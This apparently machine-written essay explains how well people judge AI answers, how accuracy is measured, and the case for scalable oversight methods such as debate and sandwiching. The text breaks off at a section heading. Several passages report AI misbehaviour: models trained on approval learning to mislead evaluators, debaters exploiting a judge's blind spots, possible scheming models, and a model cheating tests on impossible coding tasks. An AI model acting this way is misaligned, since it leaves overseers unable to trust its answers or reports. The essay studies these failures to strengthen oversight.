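# Can people tell whether an AI model's answer is correct? Human judgement and the case for scalable oversight

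## What it means to judge an answer, and how accuracy is measured

Companies that build AI models rely on people to judge whether the models' answers are correct. They use these judgements to train models and to test them before release. Users who act on an answer have also judged it. The person judging is called the evaluator, or judge, though some experiments use a second model instead. As models take on harder questions, the evaluator often knows less about the subject than the model does. Researchers can measure how often such an evaluator is right, but the result depends a good deal on what they count.

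Suppose someone with no legal training asks a model when evidence is hearsay, the kind of second-hand statement that American courts generally keep out of trials. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test that weights mistakes by how much harm they do, reproduces the reply of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party now offers as proof of its content, "unless an exclusion or exception applies". The person then has to decide whether that answer is correct.

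Most of the reply is plainly correct. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, gives the same core definition, and a non-lawyer with a search engine would find it within a minute. But the last few words confuse exclusions with exceptions. Under the US federal rules, an exclusion takes a statement out of the category of hearsay, whereas a statement that falls under an exception is still hearsay, which the court may admit anyway. *UtilityBench* treats the reply as correct, which is reasonable for most purposes because a litigant mainly cares whether the jury hears the evidence, but an examiner in evidence law might disagree. The same confusion can also produce wrong answers elsewhere. *Trace2Policy* (2026) records a language model that classed statements about the speaker's state of mind as outside hearsay, when they are hearsay admissible under an exception.

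In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to judge whether GPT-4's answers were correct. Each freelancer worked through 48 two-option questions and saw the model's reasoning and final answer. Twelve of the questions were on evidence law, and few of the freelancers had any legal background. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they had about twenty minutes per question for web research.

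### Answering, checking and comparing

Before the freelancers saw the model's answer, they answered the question themselves by moving a slider to show which option they thought was more likely. Afterwards, they checked the model's answer by judging whether it was correct. A third task is comparing, in which the evaluator sees two rival answers and picks the better one.

Success at one of these jobs predicts success at another less well than one might expect. People can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced, for instance when it cites a statute that settles the matter. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method that relies on specialists who cannot solve a problem spanning several fields but can still say that a particular option is wrong. The reverse also happens, at least with language models. Recchia and colleagues cite work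 in which models struggled to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they could solve from scratch.

The format of the task also matters. When a question has only two options, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other, so checking an answer is almost the same as answering the question. On an open question, rejecting an answer doesn't tell the evaluator what the correct one is. Even a good comparison of two answers establishes only that one is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

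A judge can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore scored separately whether a judge recognised a flawed solution as flawed and whether the judge named the flaw that experts had found.

### Where the right answer comes from

To score a verdict, researchers need a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. Experts usually decide what it is, but researchers can also use a set of tests for a program or a formal proof for a theorem.

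Experts do not always agree with one another or with the official answer. For *FindTheFlaws*, three attorneys checked each sentence of model-written arguments on evidence law. Of 254 sentences, all three accepted 104 and at least two objected to 92. Exactly one attorney objected to each of the remaining 58, more than a fifth of the total, and the researchers labelled those ambiguous. In medicine, two clinicians independently answered 319 exam questions, and on 97 of them neither gave the official answer. The researchers set these aside because they could not tell whether the question was hard, the answer key was wrong, or the clinicians, mostly trained in British practice, were disagreeing with an American exam.

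When an evaluator disagrees with the answer key, the evaluator is sometimes right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), where the judges are models, the automatic labels tracked only one planted falsehood per question, so a judge was marked wrong for flagging an answer that avoided it. Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was actually a false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had caught a different error.

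### A thousand answers

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects. (Usage varies: in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, where the judges hunt for errors, a "false positive" is a good answer flagged as bad.)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are correct. An evaluator approves 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

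| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The evaluator is right 855 + 40 = 895 times. Someone who approved all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right 900 times, and so would score slightly higher on accuracy alone.

Of the 915 approved answers, 60 are wrong. That is 6.6%, compared with 10% in the unfiltered set, so anyone who relies on approved answers will meet about a third fewer errors. But more than half of the 85 rejected answers are correct. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with the loss of a right one, and accuracy can't show that because it counts the two mistakes equally.

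The figure of 900 is the accept-everything baseline: the accuracy an evaluator would get by approving every answer, which always equals the model's own accuracy. A little algebra shows why beating it is harder than being useful. Write *p* for the share of answers that are correct, *a* for the share of correct answers the evaluator approves, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*),

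and this exceeds *p* only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *a*). In words, the evaluator must catch more wrong answers than the number of good ones thrown away. The error rate among approved answers is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*],

which falls below the original 1 − *p* whenever *f* < *a*. For that, the evaluator need only approve wrong answers less readily than right ones.

The first condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If the same evaluator, with the same 95% and 60%, judges a model that is right half the time, the evaluator scores 67.5% against a baseline of 50%. The evaluator's score equals the baseline when the model is right about 89% of the time. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the evaluator scores about 94%, which is high but below the baseline of 99%. An accuracy figure published without the baseline may therefore reflect little more than the quality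 of the model.

The baseline is not enough by itself either. A second evaluator might reject 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 50 of the 900 correct ones. This evaluator is right 900 times, the same as the rubber stamp, but catches half of the wrong answers while the rubber stamp catches none. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a reader also needs the false positive rate, which is 50% for the second evaluator and 100% for the rubber stamp.

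Rates like those in the example do occur. One clinician, whom Recchia and colleagues used as a baseline for the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, approved 92% of the correct answers and about 56% of the flawed ones. The set was deliberately full of errors, and only 62 of its 222 answers were correct. The clinician's overall accuracy was 58%, which is higher than the 28% from approving every answer but lower than the 72% from rejecting every answer.

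Percentages that share a numerator are also easy to mix up. The 60 wrong approvals in the table are 60% of the wrong answers, 6.6% of the approved answers, and 57% of the evaluator's 105 mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best judges, all of them models, were false positives. Like the 57% above, this is a share of mistakes, so it does not give the false positive rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is clearer because it reports correctness, human approval and the false positive rate side by side, so readers can see whether approval has risen faster than correctness.

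Over-reliance is accepting an AI's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A person who always defers to the AI matches the accept-everything baseline, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such deference could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

### Confidence

In many experiments, people give a probability as well as a verdict. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right on about 80% of the questions they answer with 80% confidence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sorted answers into five levels of confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaged the gaps. If people are right 39% of the time when they report 42% confidence,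 the gap at that level is three percentage points.

An evaluator can be well calibrated without being able to spot mistakes. One who reports 90% confidence in each of the thousand answers above is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which hundred are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones discrimination. Filtering out errors requires this ability. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures both calibration and discrimination for people's confidence in a model's answers.

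### Human verdicts in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Because people cannot rate every output the model tries during training, developers usually collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. Related methods learn directly from the preference data, without a reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Either way, the training signal is what people approved, which may differ from the ground truth. Random errors partly cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors, which evaluators make predictably under certain conditions,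 do not, and a model can learn to create those conditions.

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise models accurately on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues ask that this supervision stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the general idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "amplified oversight" to mean the challenge of combining people and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts.

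### Hard questions with known answers

To test scalable oversight methods, researchers need questions that are hard for the evaluator but whose answers someone else knows. If the evaluator can already answer the question, researchers learn little about supervising a model that knows more than the evaluator does. They also need a known answer to score the evaluator's verdict.

Some studies use questions that require specialist knowledge. Recchia and colleagues took law questions from a bar exam guide, changed the wording and added irrelevant details so that a search would not find the originals, and had experts confirm that each question still had a clear answer. Other studies withhold information from the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answer questions about a story that only the AIs arguing before them can read. This is convenient,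 but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that the judge's handicap is artificial. Future models will probably outdo people in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents, and a method that helps judges who lack information may not help judges who are less skilled than the model.

Sandwiching is an experimental design based on the requirement. Bowman and colleagues developed it from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who cannot reliably do the task or judge the model's work alone, try to get dependable results from the model without the experts' help. The experts then check how well they did. Many studies, including that of Bowman and colleagues, replace the experts with an existing answer key, which is cheaper but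 limits the questions to those with clear answers.

In these experiments, researchers vary what the AI does for the evaluator. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign it. Usually, the assigned answer is wrong half the time, and in many versions the evaluator may question the AI. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the evaluator picks one. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself give. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in *Open consultancy*, also wanted the AI to be trained to be as convincing as possible, but Kenton and colleagues and most later users of the term have dropped that condition.

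These choices change the score an evaluator gets by accepting every answer. An evaluator who always believes the consultant scores 50% when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate. In open consultancy, the same evaluator's score equals the model's own accuracy, which was 75% for the freelancers in *Confirmation bias*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Open consultancy is the closer match, because nobody has told the user's chatbot to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

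## Why training depends on human judgement, and how errors could spread

Research on scalable oversight began with the problem that people do not have time to check all of an AI system's work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out the problem, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner would like to reward the robot according to how happy they would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the owner looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both. The owner is competent to judge the work but lacks the time, so the remedies reduce the amount of inspection needed. For instance, the owner might inspect a small share of the work thoroughly, and the robot would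 learn which quick signals predict the result.

Two years later Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered tasks where even a thorough inspection would fail. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn those by imitation. They can judge other tasks without being able to do them, as when someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it landed. On harder tasks people can't judge the result either, because it is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two models for these cases. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw, because the opposing model gains by pointing it out. In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model mentions that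 the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when neither model expects to change the judge's mind again. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true in any particular setting.

In the same year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested training a series of assistants, each helping people evaluate the next. To train a model that writes novels, for example, people would have to read and assess each novel. A simpler model, already trained on easier judgements, could help them by summarising the plot and checking the grammar. The novel-writing model might then help them evaluate something harder still. If the first model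 is sound and each sound model leads to a sound successor, then by induction the last one is sound too. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes accumulate. Even if each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of preserving soundness, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten did.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. By then, the main concern had become the judge's lack of knowledge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both this definition and the one from 2016. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because a method that saves a competent judge's time may not help a judge who lacks the knowledge to assess the answer. The same paper reports no known documented case of a leading developer using these methods in production.

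*AI alignment is a human problem*, a recent paper from AISI by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that people's judgements enter training at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. The five bottlenecks it names are limited attention, limited expertise (which debate was meant to address), biased judgement, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and disagreement over values, where there may be no correct answer.

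Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that before relying on debate, a developer would need evidence that training had found the debaters' best strategies, and that a debater could not win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. People would also have to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

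### The premises

Put together, the argument for scalable oversight has six premises.

1. Developers train models on people's verdicts, or on reward models that predict those verdicts, so models learn to produce what people approve.
2. On some important tasks, people judging unaided approve many wrong answers, and such tasks become more common as models improve.
3. Some of these mistakes are systematic. They depend on features of the answer that the model controls, such as how confident it sounds.
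4. Training on approval pushes models towards those features, even at the cost of correctness.
5. With help from other models, people can replace a hard judgement with easier ones.
6. People make the easier judgements reliably, including on the particular questions that trained models put in front of them.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a problem, and premises 5 and 6 describe what a solution needs. A reader can therefore accept that training on approval is dangerous and still doubt that debate, or anything like it, will help. The premises also need different evidence. An experiment where people misjudge a fixed set of answers supports premise 2, but it can't establish premise 4 because it doesn't train a model on their judgements.

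Premise 1 does not cover all training. Developers can reward a model when its program passes a set of tests or when software accepts its formal proof, without anyone judging the result. The argument concerns the remaining work, where a person has to read and judge the answer.

### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose a model earns 1 when the evaluator approves an answer and 0 otherwise, and that chance flips each verdict with probability *e*. A right answer then earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*, so right answers are ahead by 1 − 2*e*. That is positive whenever *e* is below one half. A model that is right in a share *p* of cases earns

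*e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*),

which rises with *p*. Even if chance flips 30% of the verdicts, a model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.62 and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.54. The better model still wins. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08, though, and the developer needs seven or eight times as many verdicts to detect it with the same confidence. Random error therefore makes training more expensive without changing its direction. Irving and colleagues make a related point about imitation: a model that learns from people's answers can improve on them only by removing their unsystematic errors.

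A more accurate model can also receive more reward when the evaluator makes one kind of error more often than the other. If the evaluator approves a share *a* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the model's average reward is *f* + *p*(*a* − *f*), which rises with *p* as long as *a* is larger than *f*. The lenient evaluator in the earlier example, who approved 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, would still reward a model for becoming more accurate. But this reasoning assumes that *a* and *f* stay the same whatever the model writes.

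### Why systematic errors do more

Now suppose the model can answer in either of two styles, and the evaluator is easier to please in one of them.

| | Honest style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 40% |
| Approval of right answers | 80% | 90% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 40% | 65% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The honest style gets an average reward of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, and the persuasive style gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75. Training on approval therefore favours the persuasive style, even though it is wrong more often. Collecting more verdicts makes this worse, if anything, because it makes the difference in reward clearer. The honest style would have to be right 87.5% of the time to match the persuasive style's reward.

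This evaluator does not seem obviously unreliable. In both styles, they approve right answers more readily than wrong ones. They judge 70% of the honest answers and 57% of the persuasive ones correctly, whereas accepting every answer would be correct 50% and 40% of the time. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise from 60% to 75% and might conclude that the model had improved, even though the share of approved answers that are wrong had risen from a third to just over half.

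These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that real training can have this kind of effect. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the incentive using an expert whose pay depends on how good the work looks to a non-expert, which gives the expert a reason to be as persuasive as possible. On small jobs, being persuasive may amount to doing good work, but this becomes less true as the work gets harder to inspect.

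A model could learn many kinds of error from human raters. AISI lists odd prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the things that could bias a rater. The proposal for a workshop on *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* adds known psychological effects, such as an irrelevant third option changing which of two others people prefer. Its organisers say that the same effects distort the feedback used to train production systems. This is plausible, but they also say that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

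### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Much of Premise 5's appeal comes from this assumption. Peer reviewers assess papers they could not have written, and a diner can tell that a meal is bad without being able to cook. If the assumption holds generally, people can train models to do things that people cannot do themselves.

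Leike and colleagues, following Irving and colleagues, also draw support from computer science. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is finding a round trip through a network of towns that visits every town exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it on the map. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find.

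The analogy with NP is limited because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. We can infer from it that when checking is easy, it is often easier than solving, but not how many of the tasks we care about are easy to check. Some answers are also harder to check than to produce. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but someone who sees only the product has no practical way, on an ordinary computer, to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

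Defenders of the assumption can fairly reply that the stranger can ask for the two primes and check them in a moment. More generally, whoever commissions the work can reject anything that lacks a convincing demonstration and ask for another attempt. Similarly, Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but they think it holds again once the person also asks for an explanation. This helps only if people can tell good explanations from bad ones. They can check a proposed factor by dividing the product by it, but an explanation in English can convince them even when it is wrong.

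The disagreement is greater when the producer may be trying to hide something from the checker. A peer reviewer is useful without catching every mistake, but someone checking software for hidden weaknesses has to rule out every one, because an attacker needs only one good hiding place. Confirming that a stranger's program is secure can therefore be harder than writing a secure program.

Optimists reply that a second model can search for weaknesses. Finding a weakness may be very hard, but once another model has pointed to it, a person can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. This is the best argument for debate and for AI critics generally, and it changes the human's task from certifying that there are no flaws to confirming one alleged flaw. But when the critic finds nothing, whether that is reassuring depends on how good the critic is and whether it used its full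 ability. Buhl and colleagues raise a worry of this kind about obfuscated arguments. An argument may contain an error that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation, and in older versions of debate a dishonest model could use such an argument to force a draw.

People also disagree about whether a person will always recognise a flaw when shown it. Sceptics point to jury trials, where competing lawyers explain each other's errors and juries still seem to get cases wrong. This is weak support, because juries can fail for other reasons, including bad evidence and inattention. The sceptics add that if people can't recognise certain flaws, examples of them would be hard to identify. That is true in the extreme case, but researchers can look for flaws that take a layperson an hour to confirm, or ten hours, in fields such as software where a demonstration eventually settles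 the matter. The assumption that checking is easier is best treated as a claim about particular tasks, which experiments can test one at a time.

### How one blind spot can decide a debate

Premise 6 is stricter than it looks. Irving and colleagues show in theory that a debate between ideal players lets a limited judge settle a huge range of questions, including who wins a game of Go of limited length. They explain how with the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the judge can only test one number at a time. Alice must also say how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts is also false, and her opponent Bob picks that half. They keep dividing the range this way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. Alice's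 total is correct, so Bob cannot win.

But suppose the judge firmly believes that 91 is prime, and nothing Bob says about 7 × 13 will change that. Alice can now claim 78,499 primes and put the extra one in whichever range contains 91. Bob has to follow the false count down to 91, where the judge decides for Alice. This judge is right about 999,999 numbers in a million and still gives the wrong verdict whenever Alice wants it, so even very high average accuracy offers little protection. In a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI explained that if the judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge hacking.

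A modified form of debate tries to allow for such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Before the debate starts, Bob fixes a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own.

If ε is one in ten thousand, Bob can mark a hundred of the numbers below a million. He can defeat the false count of 78,499 by marking 91. But he can also defeat the true count of 78,498 by marking 97, which is prime, and declaring that it isn't. Alice can still establish the weaker claim that there are at least 78,000 primes below a million, since she can leave out every number Bob has marked and have 78,398 left. In general, Alice wins when some argument for her claim would hold even if any ε-fraction of the judge's answers were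 wrong. A rule covering every question would be too long to write down, so in practice a frozen copy of Bob would decide, question by question, whether to intervene. Sampling its decisions would show whether it intervened too often.

This protects against errors in unknown places, but what matters for safety is the fraction of questions people get wrong among those that debates actually produce. Ordinary experience gives no reason to think that fraction is small. People might be wrong on very few of the questions they ordinarily meet, and those few might still make up most of what a trained debater shows them. Buhl and colleagues' premise therefore requires good human input over the relevant distribution of questions that people judge.

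A second difficulty is that Alice cannot establish a narrow claim if all the evidence on it makes up less than ε of the questions, because Bob can mark every piece. It is also unclear how to choose ε without an answer key. Developers could give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count the disagreements. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method is easy, but it finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

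### Juries

Another response is to use more judges. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several people, and the mathematics behind the idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If seven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But voting makes the result worse if the judges are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

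Judges who are right 60% of the time on average may be right more than half the time on some questions and less than half on others. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. The average is 60%, and a jury of seven scores about 71% overall. On the misleading questions, however, the jury is right only 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would report that the jury had helped. A debater who learned to keep the argument on the misleading questions would win with wrong answers more often before the jury than before a single judge.

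In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 72% of the time about one mystery story and 29% about another. Voudouris therefore calls juries a partial remedy that helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify an error they share.

Shared errors also weaken panels less dramatically, because people who make the same mistakes give a panel fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found this with AI judges, and the best single model outperformed the whole panel. A jury of people from different backgrounds might do better, and Carro and colleagues have since tested juries with human participants. But a jury can remove a systematic error only if most of its members don't share it, and recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't achieve that.

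### When experts have no reliable verdict

In the cases so far, somebody knew the right answer, even if the judge did not. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some of the most important questions, nobody does. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into making the next generation of models safe. At each step, people would have to decide whether the evidence shows that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

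They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future model is one such task. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or smaller models built to misbehave. They must then judge how much they can learn about the powerful model from these substitutes.

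Combining many results is also difficult, because they may all rely on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the new model is safe. Suppose that each paper would certainly come out favourable if the model were safe, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. If the papers were independent, a reader who began at even odds should put the chance of scheming at 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would have made them come out favourable even if the model were scheming. The reader should then put the chance of scheming at about 9%. Treating the papers as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of nearly a hundred, even if every paper reported its own results accurately.

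Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot. Training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch, as in the two-style example. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as using a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents built from the same model would tend to repeat one another's errors, and reviewers would have much more to read.

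Current models cut corners when tasks are hard. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so this is stronger evidence of what models will attempt than of what reviewers will miss.

Science often corrects its mistakes because later work that builds on them fails, and physics did eventually abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields but argue that the correction could come too late here, since an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. They rely more on the history of science and the structure of the tasks than on measured error rates, so their argument gives a reason to distrust expert verdicts on these questions but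 doesn't show how often those verdicts are wrong.

Scalable oversight would not automatically solve this problem either. Breaking a large judgement into smaller ones still leaves some matters of opinion, such as how relevant an experiment is, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine correlated answers. Bowkis and colleagues still think the approach is worthwhile if the smaller judgements are easier than the original one, which they regard as an open question. They suggest studying it through what is in effect sandwiching, and by having people and agents work on research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. In both cases researchers would have a known answer to score against, which they lack when judging whether the next model is safe.

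## Experiments with unaided evaluators: how often people are right

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Skilled people from outside the relevant field spent over half an hour on each question, with web access, and chose the right option 34% of the time. Specialists in the field scored 65%, or 74% after a correction for clear mistakes identified later. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) quotes these scores alongside the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

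If people either know an answer or guess at random among four options, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. By this estimate, half an hour of searching gave the outsiders the answer to about one question in eight.

These people were answering the questions themselves, though, rather than checking a model's answers. If an outsider checked a model by choosing an option independently and approving the model's answer when the two matched, they would approve only 34% of the right answers. They would also approve 22% of the wrong answers if their own mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options. If the outsider and the model tended to fall for the same tempting options, the share of wrong answers approved would be higher and could reach 66%.

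Real evaluators also read the model's explanation. A sound one may let them follow a derivation they would never have found, and an unsound one may lead them into a mistake. GPQA's 34% therefore doesn't predict how often outsiders would approve a wrong answer. It does show that they know little about such questions themselves, so their judgements are likely to depend heavily on the explanation.

*FindTheFlaws*, a dataset by Recchia and colleagues, could measure how often people can tell a correct solution from a flawed one. Experts reviewed one solution of each kind for 191 GPQA questions, and tried to make the flawed one convincing to a non-expert with time to look things up. So far only models have attempted the task. The most accurate, OpenAI's o3-mini, approved only 4% of the flawed solutions but rejected more than 40% of the correct ones.

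### Medical answers from current models

Much of the recent research on medical answers scores the answers but doesn't test whether readers can judge them. It still provides a baseline by showing how often a reader who accepted every answer would be right. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* tested ChatGPT-4o in 2024 and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in 2026 on the same 61 questions. It rated 53 of the earlier answers and 57 of the later ones fully accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The other four later answers were clinically misleading.

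A patient who believed everything the 2026 model wrote would be right 93% of the time. Few lay readers are likely to do better than that, but a reader who caught even two of the misleading answers might avoid a harmful decision.

Other questions give a much lower baseline. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study of five chatbots' answers to health questions. According to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, the researchers put 50 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and two experts rated every answer. The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and nearly 20% highly problematic. The word "wrong" in the second title is too strong for the milder category. Someone who accepted every answer would be right about half the time if "somewhat problematic"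 counts as wrong, and about 80% of the time if it doesn't.

Two common ways of checking an answer, looking up its references and asking a second chatbot, are also less informative than they seem. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons but invented or misrepresented a third of its references. Some of these bad references accompanied correct answers with sound reasoning, so a reader who trusts only well-referenced answers will reject some good ones. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families answered almost every question correctly but made identical errors on the hardest ones. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore least reassuring on hard questions, where a reader most needs a second opinion.

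In studies that compare chatbots with doctors, raters usually say which answers they think are better. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that raters often judged the AI's answers more complete or helpful than a doctor's. Clinicians who looked for errors found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful ones.

People can rate an AI model highly even when some of its answers contain errors. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* describes AmyloGPT, a chatbot that uses a 2020 Japanese guideline to answer questions about a heart disease called cardiac amyloidosis. Raters who did not know the source of each answer scored AmyloGPT's answers above those of five cardiologists. The researchers later found inaccurate statements in its answers about newer treatments.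 They had not looked systematically for fabricated claims or dangerous advice, so the ratings can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

Raters may recognise a chatbot's answers even when the source is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on medicines, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each recognised at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI-written. The chatbot's median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians. If raters know which answer came from a chatbot, their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of chatbots.

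### Professionals checking flawed answers

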